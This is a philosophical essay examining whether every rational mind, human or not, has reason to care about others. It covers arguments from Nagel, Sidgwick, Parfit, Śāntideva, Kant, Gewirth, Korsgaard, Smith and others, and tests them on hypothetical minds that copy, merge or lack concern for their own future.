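Nagel seems to assume that a judgement motivates me only if I recognise it as a judgement about my own reasons, or can infer one from it. Otherwise I could know that a certain person had a reason, know that I was that person, and remain unmoved. Nagel also has to exclude information about who I am from the impersonal standpoint, or an egoist's impersonal judgements would motivate the egoist. But without that information, I can't recognise any judgement as being about my own reasons. So no impersonal judgement can motivate anyone, and people who accept agent-neutral reasons are no better off than egoists.

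Sturgeon imagines a baseball player who believes that the runner on first base has a reason to try to steal second. The player may think that only the runner has this reason, but it will move him if he also knows that he is the runner. Nagel might say that "everyone has a reason to want this" needs no such addition, because it already covers whoever is thinking it. But to be moved by it, the thinker still has to conclude "so I have a reason", which is a first-person thought. If Nagel allows that thought, it is hard to see why the baseball player may not add "and the runner is me".

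Nagel gave up the argument. Piper views it more favourably and concludes that it at least provides the conceptual resources to show that a rational being cannot escape ethical principles.

Thomas tries to revive Nagel's conclusion by a different route. He imagines an impersonal observer who knows every fact about every conscious experience and controls what everybody does. The observer has no reason to make person A put A's interests ahead of person B's, because B's experiences are just as real. Thomas argues that this doesn't change if the observer "jumps" into A's mind. The observer already knew that A feels like A and that B feels like B, so it learns nothing important, even if it seems to have discovered that it is A. He concludes that "this happiness is mine" adds no information that could give anyone a reason.

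An example from the philosopher John Perry makes this harder to accept. Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was the shopper and stopped to fix it. He could have had a complete description of the shop and still not known to check his own trolley. Thomas can accept this, because he allows that we need to know who we are to know what we can do. He denies only that knowing who we are gives us new reasons. But an egoist can say that each person has reason to favour herself, without claiming that A learned a new fact. The observer could know this principle in advance and apply it to A and B alike. The observer also has no values of its own, as Thomas acknowledges, so it is even-handed only because nothing inclines it either way, and it would be equally even-handed if it let both of them starve.

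### Nagel's later and weaker view

In a postscript to *The Possibility of Altruism*, Nagel weakened his claim. He now thought he had shown only that every agent-relative reason has an agent-neutral counterpart, and that agent-relative reasons might still have some force of their own. By *The View from Nowhere* (Nagel, 1986), he no longer believed that every agent-relative reason has such a counterpart. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro may have a good reason to climb it, but her desire alone gives strangers no reason to help her.

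This change answers the common complaint that if every reason is agent-neutral, each of us has to weigh everyone else's aims alongside our own, and ours are likely to be outweighed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Nagel's early view requires too much altruism, while egoism requires none.

Nagel continued to treat pain as agent-neutral. In *The Limits of Objectivity*, lectures he gave in 1979, he imagines people in hospital with severe burns after a fire. One of them says he understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, but asks why his neighbour's groans should give him any reason to want the neighbour to have one. Nagel thinks the question is crazy, because the neighbour's pain is just as awful and its awfulness is the reason. He argues that if pain were bad only for its owner, someone in pain would have to say that he has a reason to take an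 aspirin but that there is no reason for him to have one. In *The View from Nowhere*, he adds that the idea of oneself plays no part in how bad one's own pain seems, and that people want their pain to stop because of what it is like.

That last point is true of most pain, but it doesn't rule out an agent-relative reason. A hungry wolf presumably doesn't think "this hunger is mine", yet it is still moved by its own hunger and not the deer's.

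Nagel no longer says that the egoist is inconsistent. He mentions Hume's remark that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched does not go against reason. Nagel says that a person with this preference may have made no logical error but is unreasonable. There is no proof that pain is bad for everyone, and he thinks none is needed, because the claim becomes hard to resist once we look at pain from outside our own position.

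This is a considerable retreat for a claim about all minds. Inconsistency is a fault in anything that has beliefs, but what "we cannot help believing" may depend on who "we" are. Nagel says that beings like ourselves cannot help making value judgements from a detached standpoint. The reasoner in the station can take up that standpoint as easily as we can, but may make no value judgements from it.

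The lectures do remove one obstacle for unusual minds, because Nagel thinks we can form a concept of experiences we could never have or imagine, such as how scrambled eggs taste to a cockroach. A mind that had never felt pain could likewise know that pain is an experience and that nearly everyone who has it wants it to end. Hume would have denied that such a mind could have a proper idea of pain, but on Nagel's view it would have evidence that pain is bad, even without knowing exactly what pain is like.

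### Sidgwick's dualism

Henry Sidgwick had already concluded, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), that reason cannot refute a consistent egoist. He accepted an axiom of benevolence, on which one person's good matters no more than another's. He also thought it reasonable for each person to aim at her own greatest happiness. If these aims conflict, reason supports both and gives no way to choose between them. Sidgwick called this the dualism of practical reason, and he ended the first edition with the word "failure". A God who rewarded the benevolent would remove the conflict, but Sidgwick was unwilling to believe in one merely to solve a problem in ethics.

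Sidgwick could not dismiss egoism because he thought the distinction between one individual and another is real and fundamental. He held that each person is concerned with the quality of their own existence in a way that they are not concerned with anyone else's. He did not see how anyone could prove that this distinction makes no difference to what is ultimately rational for a person to pursue.

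A man who will have a toothache next winter will eventually feel it himself, but he will never feel a stranger's toothache. This difference weakens Nagel's comparison between times and people. The man can also expect to benefit from a bad afternoon at the dentist, because he will enjoy the comfortable winter that follows. If he suffers so that a stranger can have a comfortable winter, the stranger's comfort does not compensate him.

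Sidgwick thought that argument could move an egoist who says that her happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, and not just for her. She can hardly deny that an equal amount of happiness is as good when somebody else has it. But an egoist who says only that she ought to seek her own happiness makes no claim about what is good from that point of view. Her claim generalises only to "each person ought to seek their own happiness", which she can accept.

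Sidgwick also noticed that if an egoist may ask why she should give up her happiness for someone else's, it must be fair to ask her why she should give up a present pleasure for a greater one later. Someone who thinks, like Hume, that a self is only a series of experiences might wonder why one part of the series should care about another. Derek Parfit later took this argument further than Sidgwick had.

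### Parfit's attack from two sides

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argues that egoism occupies an awkward position between impartial benevolence and the present-aim theory, according to which each person has most reason to do what would best fulfil the aims she has now.

| View | Do my reasons depend on who I am? | Do they depend on what time it is? |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial benevolence | No | No |
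| Egoism | Yes | No |
| Present-aim theory | Yes | Yes |

The egoist has to answer both the benevolent person and the present-aim theorist, and any argument she uses against one helps the other. She rejects benevolence by saying that a stranger's pain gives her no reason to prevent it because it isn't hers. The present-aim theorist can reply that her own pain next year gives her no reason to prevent it either, if she doesn't care about it now, because it isn't happening now. If she answers that when a pain occurs makes no difference to how bad it is, the benevolent person will say the same about whose pain it is.

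The egoist can resist the argument if the boundary between people is special. Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care what will happen to him on Tuesdays. This looks irrational, because whether a pain falls on a Tuesday has nothing to do with how bad it is. The boundary around a person seems much less arbitrary, as Sidgwick thought, but Parfit tries to show that it is less important than it seems.

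Parfit asks us to imagine that he is one of three identical triplets. His body is fatally injured, and so are his brothers' brains. Surgeons transplant half of his brain into each brother's body, and both of the people who wake up remember his life and have his character. If only one transplant had worked, most of us would say that he had survived. But the two survivors are different people, so he cannot be both, and there is no reason to say he is one rather than the other. It seems to follow that he no longer exists. Yet his relation to each survivor contains everything it would have contained if the other operation had failed, and Parfit doesn't see how a double success could be as bad as death.

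Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological continuity and connectedness, which include links of memory, intention and character, rather than identity. Some of these links hold to different degrees, and a person usually has fewer of them with herself in 40 years than with herself tomorrow. If these links are what justify concern for one's own future, a person may be justified in caring less about her distant future. Parfit thought that great imprudence might then be wrong for much the same reason as harming someone else.

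Parfit wrote that when he stopped believing his identity was a deep further fact, he felt closer to other people and cared less about the rest of his own life. But his argument doesn't require both changes. He thought it defensible to claim that without such a fact, we have no reason for special concern about our own futures. Someone who accepted this could stop going to the dentist without becoming more generous. Similarly, the present-aim theory supports a man who wants only to count blades of grass as much as a woman who most wants to help refugees.

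Emily Pronin and her colleagues reported in 2008 that people treat their future selves somewhat like strangers. They asked students how much of a disgusting drink they would swallow for an experiment. The students chose smaller amounts to drink straight away than they chose for their future selves, and they chose similar amounts for their future selves and for other people. They treated their future selves and other people alike, but they did so by being careless about their own futures.

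Another reply, from Mark Johnston, is that ordinary self-concern never depended on a deep fact about identity. People care about themselves, their families and their friends without a theory of what a person is, so losing such a theory gives them no reason to stop. Puzzle cases such as the double transplant may give people reason to extend this concern without undermining it. Johnston's reply seems right about why people are prudent. It also protects the egoist, who can go on caring about herself without claiming to have a special place in the universe.

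### Śāntideva on suffering without an owner

The eighth-century Indian Buddhist monk Śāntideva reached a more altruistic conclusion from a more radical view of the self. In chapter 8 of the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, his guide for people who seek awakening for the sake of all beings, he argues roughly as follows.

1. You ignore other people's suffering because it does not hurt you.
2. Your future suffering does not hurt you now either, but you protect yourself against it.
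3. You may say that you will be the one who suffers. But this is a mistake, because the person who dies and the person who is later reborn are not the same.
4. A series of mental states is like a queue, and a collection of them is like an army. Neither is anything over and above its members, so there is no self to own the suffering.
5. Suffering without an owner is neither mine nor yours. If it should be prevented at all, it should be prevented wherever it occurs.

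Śāntideva expects an opponent to say that each sufferer should deal with their own pain. He replies that a hand helps a foot, although the foot's pain is not the hand's. The opponent could answer that the hand and the foot belong to one person, but this relies on the kind of unity Śāntideva has just denied.

The last step of Śāntideva's argument is the weakest. He says that nobody disputes that suffering should be prevented, and that if it need not be, then one's own suffering need not be prevented either. His readers are unlikely to accept the second option, because they want to avoid pain. But they may want to avoid it only because they think of it as theirs. If he persuades them that it isn't, they may lose their reason for prudence without gaining one for altruism.

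He could reply that pain is bad in itself, whether or not it has an owner. This is close to Nagel's later view and may well be true. But then the claim about pain supports most of the conclusion. Nagel believes in selves and still thinks that a stranger's pain matters. Someone who denied both selves and the badness of pain would have no reason to help anyone. The absence of a self removes one excuse for partiality, which matters to someone who already thinks that pain should stop.

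Some evidence also suggests that denying the self does not reliably make people generous. In *Death and the Self* (2018), Shaun Nichols and his colleagues questioned Tibetan Buddhist monks, lay Buddhists, Hindus and Westerners. The monks denied most firmly that the self continues through time. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, they were also the most afraid of death and the least willing to give up a slightly longer life so that someone else could live longer. Answers about hypothetical choices are weak evidence of how people behave. Śāntideva also thought his argument needed long meditation to take effect, but the monks had studied these ideas for years.

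### How the attribute does on the four tests

Newborns don't see themselves as lasting through time, and a few adults seem to lack much of the capacity to do so. After a motorcycle accident in 1981, Kent Cochrane, known in research as K.C., could not recall any event from his life. When psychologists asked what he would do the next day, he said his mind was blank. Yet he performed normally on tests of understanding what other people think and feel. The philosopher Galen Strawson says he has little sense that the self he is now was there in the past or will be there in the future, and he denies that this makes him a worse friend. So human concern for others probably doesn't depend on a vivid sense of one's own future.

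It is also doubtful that all minds have the capacity. Western scrub jays, members of the crow family, store food in places where they have learned to expect no breakfast. This may be planning, but it doesn't show that a jay thinks of itself as one bird among others. A more capable mind would probably need to represent itself, because its plans have to allow for what it will be able to do tomorrow. But it could represent itself without being concerned for itself. A mind that cares only about proving theorems may plan for the next century and protect its own hardware only because that helps it prove more theorems.

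An egoist can accept that others are as real as she is and still not be concerned for them. To reach altruism, she must also accept that her good gives her reasons because it is good, not because it is hers. In 1970, Nagel tried to show that denying this premise is incoherent. If his argument had succeeded, it would have established the case for altruism for every mind that can think of itself impersonally. Without it, Sidgwick's egoist can refuse the premise.

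The argument is stronger on motivation. Nagel thinks that anyone who really accepts that a pain is bad for everyone is committed to wanting it to stop, so a mind that accepted his conclusion and remained wholly unmoved would not have understood it. But this commitment makes the conclusion harder to accept. A mind that has never wanted anything for others can agree that they are in pain and that they want it to end, without wanting it to end itself. Even people can be overwhelmed by a vivid sense of how many others are suffering, and turn away.

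### Minds that copy, merge or have no stake in their future

For a mind that could copy itself, splitting as in Parfit's double transplant would be an ordinary event. If such a mind will split into two tonight and cares about its future for Parfit's reasons, it should care about both successors, although they will be different individuals. It might agree that one of them will do a job tomorrow that lowers that successor's welfare by 3 units and raises the other's by 5, because from its present position this is a net gain of 2.

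In the morning, the successor who has to do the job has a prudential reason to refuse, because it will never enjoy the other successor's 5 units. The original mind cared about both successors because it was continuous with each of them, but they are not continuous with each other. They might still cooperate because they are alike or because they keep promises, but those are different grounds. Concern for one's copies also wouldn't include anyone else, so a mind could be devoted to a million copies of itself and still leave the man on his bench.

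Two minds that expected to merge would have a self-interested reason to care about each other beforehand, but only about conditions that would affect the merged mind. Each would have an interest in whatever the other would bring into the merger, such as an injury or a lasting fear. But if one were in pain beforehand and the merger would leave no trace of it, the other would have no self-interested reason to relieve it.

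A mind might also have no concern for its own future. It could expect to end when it finishes its present task and not care. An argument that starts from prudence would then have no concern for the future to extend to others, and Śāntideva's opponent could hardly accuse such a mind of favouring itself. If it has a reason to help the man in the station, that reason must come from something else. Nagel's later claim that pain is bad whoever has it would still apply, because it concerns the man's pain and not the observer's future.

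## Arguments from being an agent who acts on reasons

A mind that does not care what happens to it tomorrow may still care how its present task turns out. Such a mind has a purpose, looks for ways to achieve it, and can compare them. Philosophers call such a being an agent. Constitutivists think that some norms follow from what it is to be an agent, and several philosophers have argued that concern for others is among them. If they are right, the non-human reasoner in the station ought to help the man on the bench, even if it has no sympathy for him and no interest in its own future.

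### Kant on a world in which nobody helps

Kant, in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), wrote that the rule against lying is "not valid for men alone" and that other rational beings must follow it too. He thought that a moral law must hold with absolute necessity, so it cannot depend on human nature or human circumstances and has to come from reason itself.

Everything in nature follows laws, as a stone does when it falls, but Kant thought that only rational beings act on their idea of a law. A woman who keeps a promise because she thinks people should keep their promises is acting on a principle she could state and reconsider. Kant calls this ability the will. A being whose will was always controlled by reason would always do the right thing. Humans have inclinations that conflict with reason, so they experience the moral law as a command.

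The principle on which someone acts is her maxim. Kant's test is whether she could will that everyone act on it. Some maxims fail because a world in which everyone followed them is impossible. If everybody who needed money made false promises to repay it, nobody would believe such promises, and there would be no point in making one. A maxim of never helping anyone fails differently. Kant imagines a prosperous man who sees others struggling and thinks it is no business of his. He takes nothing from them and does not envy them, but he has no wish to help. Kant concedes that the human race could survive perfectly well if everyone thought this way. But he denies that the man can will such a world, roughly for these reasons:

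1. The man has ends, and a rational being who wills an end also wills the means to it.
2. His powers are limited, so some of his ends may turn out to need other people's help.
3. In a world in which nobody helps, that help would never come.
4. If he willed that world, he would be giving up means that he also wills.
5. He therefore cannot consistently will it, and must abandon his maxim.

Kant asks only whether the man could will a world in which no one helps others. The argument doesn't depend on his getting help in return, since his indifference would not bring about that world and he may be rich enough never to need help. If he can't will it, he has to be willing to help people who will never do anything for him. He can't make it his policy never to help, though he need not help on every occasion.

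### Minds that need no help

Henry Sidgwick objected that a strong man might weigh his chances and decide that he would gain more than he lost from a world without help, because helping others would probably bring him more trouble than it saved. Sidgwick also imagined someone so independent that he would endure any hardship rather than accept help.

Barbara Herman, a Kantian philosopher, replied in the 1980s that neither man can be sure he will never need help to achieve an end he cannot give up. Staying alive and able to act is one such end, because he cannot pursue any other end without it. However tough either man is, he might one day lie unconscious by a road and need someone's help to survive.

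This is a good reply on behalf of humans, but it relies on human vulnerability. A mind that could meet all its own needs would lose nothing by willing a world without help. Few minds are likely to be so self-sufficient. Even the mind that cares only about proving theorems needs electricity and spare parts, so it can't will that nobody ever supply them. The argument therefore applies to a wide range of minds, including minds without emotions, but not to every rational being. Kant could say that the moral law is the same for all rational beings and requires help only from those who might need it, but then a self-sufficient mind would have no duty to help, even though it could do so most easily.

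A dependent mind could also choose a narrower maxim, such as helping machines that break down but never animals that fall ill. It will never be an animal, so it would lose nothing if everyone adopted this maxim. A Kantian would probably reply that the difference between machines and animals is irrelevant, because the machine wants help with its ends and would want it whatever it was made of. That is plausible, but the test alone does not determine which differences are relevant.

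A mind might also ask why it should apply the test at all. In 1785 Kant tried to derive morality from freedom. Three years later, in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he tried instead to derive freedom from morality. Korsgaard wrote in 2024 that the later argument is closer to the truth, but a successful argument must combine parts of both. If the argument has to start from our awareness that the moral law binds us, it will have little force for a mind without that awareness.

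### Gewirth's derivation

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from something every agent has to accept. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he argued that an agent with any purpose contradicts herself unless she grants rights to all other agents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out the main steps, and Gewirth's *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?* defends them against critics. The argument goes roughly as follows.

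1. I do X for purpose E.
2. E is good.
3. I can't achieve any purpose without freedom and well-being, so they are goods I need whatever I want.
4. I must therefore have them.
5. Other people ought at least not to take them away.
6. I have rights to freedom and well-being.
7. I have these rights because I am an agent with purposes.
8. All agents have rights to freedom and well-being.

In step 2, "good" means only that the agent thinks E is worth achieving. A burglar may think this about stealing silver. Freedom is control over one's behaviour through informed and unforced choice. Well-being includes whatever an agent needs to act at all, such as life, health and food. It also includes protection from things that reduce her abilities, such as theft and lies, and access to things that increase them, such as education and income.

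Gewirth's argument for rights starts from judgements that each agent has to make from her own point of view, not from the fact that people need things such as food. Strictly speaking, he concludes only that every rational agent must believe that all agents have rights, not that they do have them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this makes no practical difference, because an agent could have no better reason to follow a principle than that she cannot consistently reject it.

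A very intelligent mind might try to avoid step 7 by claiming that its rights rest on its intelligence, so it owes nothing to less intelligent minds. Gewirth replies that it would then have to accept that it would have no rights if it were less intelligent. But steps 1 to 6 commit it to claiming those rights as long as it is an agent. If those steps are sound, no agent can reserve these rights for an elite.

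The rights also include a right to be helped. An agent must help others who cannot secure freedom or well-being for themselves if she can do so without losing anything comparable. The reasoner in the station could help the man without any loss, so by Gewirth's principle it ought to.

### From needing something to having a right to it

The most doubtful move is from step 4 to step 5. Gewirth defends it by arguing that an agent who denies step 5 contradicts step 4. If she denies step 5, she accepts that other people may take away her freedom and well-being, and so that it is permissible for her not to have them. But in step 4 she said that she must have them.

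Suppose that two shipwrecked sailors are swimming towards a plank that can hold only one of them, and each will die without it. The first sailor can think "I must have that plank", and fight for it, without thinking that the second ought to let him have it. He may even think that the second would be a fool to hold back. He can believe without contradiction that he "must" have the plank and that the other man "may" take it, because "must" refers to what his own purposes require, and "may" means that the other man has no reason not to take it.

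Gewirth would reply that "must" and "may" have to refer to the same standard, which is what the agent needs to act. By that standard, the first sailor can't say that the second may take the plank. But then "he ought not to take it" means only that the first sailor needs him not to, and the second sailor can agree with this and keep swimming. If every agent makes the same kind of claim, then every agent needs freedom and well-being. This is true, but it gives no agent a reason to protect anyone else's. To reach a moral conclusion, Gewirth needs "ought" to describe what other people have reason to do, and the agent's own needs don't establish that.

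The philosopher Martin Golding objected that someone with no interest in morality need not use words like "ought" and "right" about other people, even to deny that they have duties to her. Gewirth had already raised this objection against himself and agreed that it would be conclusive if she could do without such words, but he thinks she can't. He argues that if her life is in danger and only X will save her, she must think "I ought to do X", then "I ought to be free to do X", and therefore "others ought not to stop me". But this argument moves from advice to herself to a demand on other people. A mountaineer who ought to get down before dark needs the storm to hold off, but she doesn't think that the storm ought to hold off. A mind that thought about people the way she thinks about the storm could plan its survival without making a demand on anyone.

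Gewirth points out that slaves have claimed rights against masters who never agreed to recognise them, which is a good reply to the suggestion that rights claims depend on an agreement. But a slave who claims the right to be free usually means that slavery is wrong, not only that freedom would serve her purposes.

Donald Regan questions the third step. He argues that an agent need not value nearly as much freedom as Gewirth supposes, because much of it would serve purposes she doesn't have. *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) replies that a prudent agent has to identify with the role of an agent in general. This makes sense for humans, who change their minds and cannot foresee everything they will want, but less sense for a mind that will only ever want to prove theorems.

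### Korsgaard on valuing one's own humanity

Korsgaard argues in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that consistency alone cannot establish Gewirth's conclusion. Consistency may require me to admit that your desires give you reasons, just as mine give me reasons, but it cannot require me to treat your reasons as my own. Her own argument starts from a different point.

1. A human being can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. To decide, she needs a reason.
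2. What she counts as a reason depends on how she sees herself, for example as a mother, a doctor or a friend. Korsgaard calls these descriptions practical identities.
3. She could give up any one of these identities, but without any she would have no reasons and could not act.
4. She needs a practical identity because she is human, by which Korsgaard means a reflective being that needs reasons. When she acts on her other identities, she is treating her humanity as a source of value.
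5. She must therefore value her own humanity if she values anything.
6. Reasons are public, so she must value other people's humanity too.

A non-human mind that reflected on its desires would have "humanity" in this sense, which does not require being a member of the human species. The fourth step is open to doubt, however, because someone can value a thing without valuing what leads her to value it. A man who loves gambling, for example, may wish he were not the kind of person who loves it. Korsgaard would probably reply that he can't think his choices are worth making while thinking that he himself is worth nothing.

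G. A. Cohen raised the case of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. If practical identities create obligations, his identity may oblige him to kill someone. Korsgaard accepts that the Mafioso has an obligation of a sort, but thinks that if he reflected further he would see that he ought to give up the role. This is plausible only if he must consider his victims' humanity as well as his own when he reflects, so her answer to Cohen relies on the sixth step.

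### Whether reasons are public

Korsgaard supports that step with Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument against a private language. If only one person could ever understand a word, nothing would count as her using it wrongly, so it would have no meaning. Korsgaard thinks that reasons, too, cannot be private. In her example, a student comes to a teacher's door and asks to talk. The teacher has a letter to finish and suggests three o'clock the next day, and the student agrees. They are looking for a time that suits them both, so each one's reasons count for the other. Similarly, if someone calls your name in the street, you can't hear it as mere noise, and you need a reason not to stop.

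This is a fair description of how people on good terms treat each other. But a reason can be public in the sense that anyone could understand it, or in the sense that everyone has it, and Wittgenstein's argument supports at most the first. Each player in a tennis final understands why the other wants to win, but has no reason to help her. An egoist's reasons are just as easy to understand. The student and the teacher reach an agreement easily, but they probably had some regard for each other already. Two enemy commanders can also agree on a time for a truce, and each may consider the other army's needs only because there will be no truce otherwise.

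The reasoner in the station could understand every word the man says. If he asks for help, it knows that he is making a request and what he wants it to do. Korsgaard would say that understanding him gives it a reason to help. But it may understand the request the way a visitor understands the rules of a religion she doesn't follow, without taking them to apply to her.

### Smith's ideal agent

Michael Smith argues from what would make an agent ideal. In his 2018 lecture *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?*, he describes an agent as a being that can know what the world is like and realise its desires. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he thinks we can rank agents by how well they act, just as we can rank parasites by how well they feed off a host without approving of parasites. Ideal agents have their capacities as robustly as possible, so they would know the world whatever it was like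 and realise their desires whatever those were.

These capacities can conflict. Suppose an agent wants to believe that grass is red. It can't realise this desire while knowing that grass is green. Smith concludes that an ideal agent must also have a desire, usually stronger than its others, not to interfere with its own knowledge. The same problem arises over time, because realising a desire today could destroy the agent's ability to learn or to get what it wants next year. An ideal agent must therefore want to help its later self keep these abilities and to avoid interfering with their use.

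Smith then extends these desires to cover other agents. An agent's neighbours can threaten its capacities just as its earlier self can. Even if they leave it alone, its success is fragile, because they might have wanted to stop it. It would be more secure among ideal agents who wanted to help every agent and interfere with none. If one of them lost this desire, it would know that it was open to criticism and could use self-control to behave as before. Smith infers that ideal agents live among other ideal agents, and that each wants to help the others and not interfere with them. He thinks that this gives even non-ideal agents reasons to help and not interfere, as long as they can understand such reasons.

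### Why an ideal agent should care about anyone else

Like Nagel, Smith compares other people with one's later self, and the comparison fails at a similar point. If I care about my later self, I protect my own capacities, but if I care about my neighbour, I protect hers. My capacities become more secure if she cares about me, but this doesn't require me to care about her. A ruler whose subjects were all devoted to helping everyone could be perfectly secure without caring about any of them.

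Smith would say that the ruler isn't an ideal agent. If indifference were no fault in him, it would be no fault in his subjects either, and they could turn against him without any failure of reason. Smith thinks we should prefer a theory on which indifference is a fault, because ideal agents would be more secure if such a theory were true.

Indifference to others isn't a failure of reason just because it would suit every agent if it were. Similarly, a tapeworm would be more secure if other tapeworms left it plenty of room, but it doesn't follow that leaving room for others is part of being a good tapeworm.

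Smith acknowledges that he has not yet shown that his conception of an ideal agent is the best one. He also says that his earlier argument in *The Moral Problem* (1994) failed. There he suggested that ideal reasoners would all come to want the same things as they made their moral beliefs more coherent. He now imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who do this with equal care. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, while Shcanlon adopts a theory on which some acts are wrong even if they have the best results. The method doesn't show which of them has made a mistake. Sharon Street's coherent eccentrics, who value very strange things without inconsistency, are more extreme examples of the same difficulty. Smith's newer argument avoids this difficulty by starting from agency instead of moral beliefs, but he has to explain why a good agent must want anything for others.

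### Enoch's shmagent

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, argues that even if someone managed to derive concern for others from agency, this would not be enough. Somebody who moves a knight along the diagonal isn't playing chess correctly, but this matters only if she has a reason to play chess. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim the constitutivist says all agents have. If we tell it that it can't count as an agent without this aim, it says it is happy to be a shmagent. To change its mind, we would have to give it a reason to be an agent, and Enoch thinks this reason cannot itself come from the nature of agency.

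Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that a shmagent that asks for a reason is already an agent, because considering what there is reason to do is an exercise of agency. Someone can stop playing chess while she considers whether to go on, but she is still an agent while she considers whether to be one. This is true even of a person who is deciding whether to end her life.

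In 2011 Enoch answered that it doesn't matter whether anyone could occupy the shmagent's position. Suppose a philosopher publishes a paper arguing that writing papers corrupts philosophy. She may be inconsistent, but other people who write papers still have to consider whether she is right. Agents can likewise ask whether they have reason to pursue the aims they cannot help having. A prisoner forced to play chess every day may still have no reason to try to win.

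Ferrero claims only that nobody can challenge agency from outside it. He accepts that agents who examine their own agency may not be able to justify it. Paakkunainen, in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* (2018), argues that this need not worry constitutivists, because agency could give agents reasons to act even if there were no reason to be an agent. This seems right, since a woman can have reasons to look after her child even if she had no reason to become a mother.

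Ferrero's reply is less helpful if the question is whether all minds have reason to care about others. By agency he means the ability to respond to reasons and to take part in asking for and giving them. He accepts that some beings may be wholly indifferent to agency, though nobody could argue with them. One such being might be a capable mind that forms beliefs on evidence and chooses effective means to its goals, but never asks whether those goals are worth pursuing. It wouldn't challenge the norms of agency, but they wouldn't apply to it. Constitutivists could define agency more broadly to include this mind, but concern for others would then be harder to derive from agency.

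### Beings that suffer but do not act on reasons

If agency is also what makes a being matter, some beings that can suffer may have little protection. Arval Morris accused Gewirth of holding an elitist view of human rights, on which more capable agents would have more rights. Gewirth replied that being someone with purposes she wants to fulfil is not a matter of degree, so all normal adults have equal rights. But he accepted that people without the abilities of an agent have fewer. His example was Karen Ann Quinlan, a young American woman who had permanently lost consciousness. He thought people with serious mental disabilities also have reduced rights, in proportion to their abilities. Eva Feder Kittay's daughter Sesha would presumably be one of them, although she can suffer as much as anyone.

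Kant thought that we have no duties to animals. He still condemned cruelty to them, but because it makes people callous towards one another.

Smith's view covers more beings. He counts infants, kangaroos, magpies, great white sharks and perhaps some insects as agents, because desires and simple beliefs explain what they do. These agents cannot understand that they are open to criticism, so he does not think they have reasons they ought to act on. But if an ideal agent wants to help all agents, it presumably wants to help them too. It should also want to help a machine that has beliefs and desires but feels nothing. Smith means help with knowing the world and realising desires. If a magpie had a constant mild pain that didn't affect its abilities, the pain would matter on this view only because the magpie wanted it to stop.

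Korsgaard includes animals with a different argument. She thinks we can't hear an animal's cries as mere noise any more than we can a person's words, because the cries mean there is a reason to change the animal's situation. This reason seems to come from the animal's pain. It doesn't come from the reflective humanity with which her argument began, because an animal can't step back from its desires and ask whether to act on them.

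## Arguments from the badness of suffering

If an animal's cries give us a reason to help it, as Korsgaard thinks, the reason seems to come from how the animal feels, regardless of its abilities. Philosophers call the felt goodness or badness of an experience its valence. Migraines, grief, nausea and fear all have negative valence. Perhaps valence can ground concern for others directly, without any premise about planning or agency.

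According to this argument, anyone who has had a bad migraine knows from experience, without needing a theory, that it was bad. It was bad because of how it felt. A stranger's migraine feels much the same, so it is bad too, regardless of who has it. Any mind that knows this therefore has a reason to prevent migraines wherever they occur. If the argument works, the reasoner in the station has a reason to help the man on the bench, whatever its own sympathies, plans or needs.

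### "Bad for me" and "bad, whoever has it"

Skarsaune points out in *Darwin and Moral Realism* that "pain is bad" can mean two things. It can mean that pain is bad for the person who has it, so that she has a reason to prevent it, or that pain is bad full stop, so that everyone who can prevent it has a reason to do so. The argument from the badness of suffering depends on the second, agent-neutral claim.

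A woman with a migraine seems to know from experience that the pain is bad for her. It is less clear that experience could also teach her that the pain is bad in a way that gives other people reason to relieve it. She could attend to the throbbing for hours without finding out what people in the next town have reason to do. She may be sure that the same pain would feel just as bad to someone else, but an egoist can agree with that. A debt of a hundred pounds is equally large whoever owes it, but only the debtor has to pay it, and the egoist can say that pain likewise gives a reason to relieve it only to the person who feels it.

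### Rawlette on felt badness

One way to close this gap is to argue that badness is part of the experience itself. Rawlette (2008), in *Normative qualia and a robust moral realism*, analyses goodness and badness as felt qualities. She argues that all positive experiences share a quality that we can describe accurately only by calling it goodness, and that negative experiences share an opposite quality. In *The feeling of value* (2016), she criticises philosophers for looking for value in external states of affairs or treating it as something the mind projects onto them. On her view, pain is itself bad, rather than a sign that something bad is happening, and we get our basic idea of badness from feeling it.

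If this is right, the badness of the man's pain is as real as the pain, and it is there whether or not any passer-by cares. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore objected to theories of this kind that, whatever natural property we identify with goodness, we can still sensibly ask whether things that have it are good. Rawlette thinks she can answer Moore, and her view does make the question harder to ask, at least about the feeling alone. We may doubt that a torturer's enjoyment is good, because of what it leads him to do or because he does not deserve it, but it is much stranger to doubt that agony, apart from its causes and effects, is bad to feel.

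If "bad" only names a felt quality, the reasoner can agree that the man's experience has it, as it can agree that lemons are sour, and still ask why it should do anything. If "bad" also means that everyone has a reason to prevent the experience, we need further grounds for thinking that pain is bad in this sense. Rawlette could say that pain feels like something that ought to stop, but it feels that way to the person in pain, not to the reasoner.

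### Sidgwick's axiom of benevolence

Sidgwick tried to close the gap with a principle of reason instead of a feeling. In *The Methods of Ethics* he looked for moral principles as self-evident as the axioms of mathematics. He began with the good of one person over her whole life, which we work out by comparing what is good at different times without counting a later time for less just because it is later. He thought we could work out universal good in the same way, by comparing the goods of different individuals. He then found two principles self-evident:

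1. From "the point of view of the universe", one individual's good is no more important than another's, unless more good is likely to come about in one case.
2. A rational being ought to aim at good in general, and not only at some part of it.

It follows that each of us ought to care about anyone else's good as much as our own, except when that good is smaller or we are less sure we can bring it about. Suppose I have one pill that would spare either me four hours of migraine or a stranger six hours of the same pain. If nothing else is at stake, I ought to give it to the stranger.

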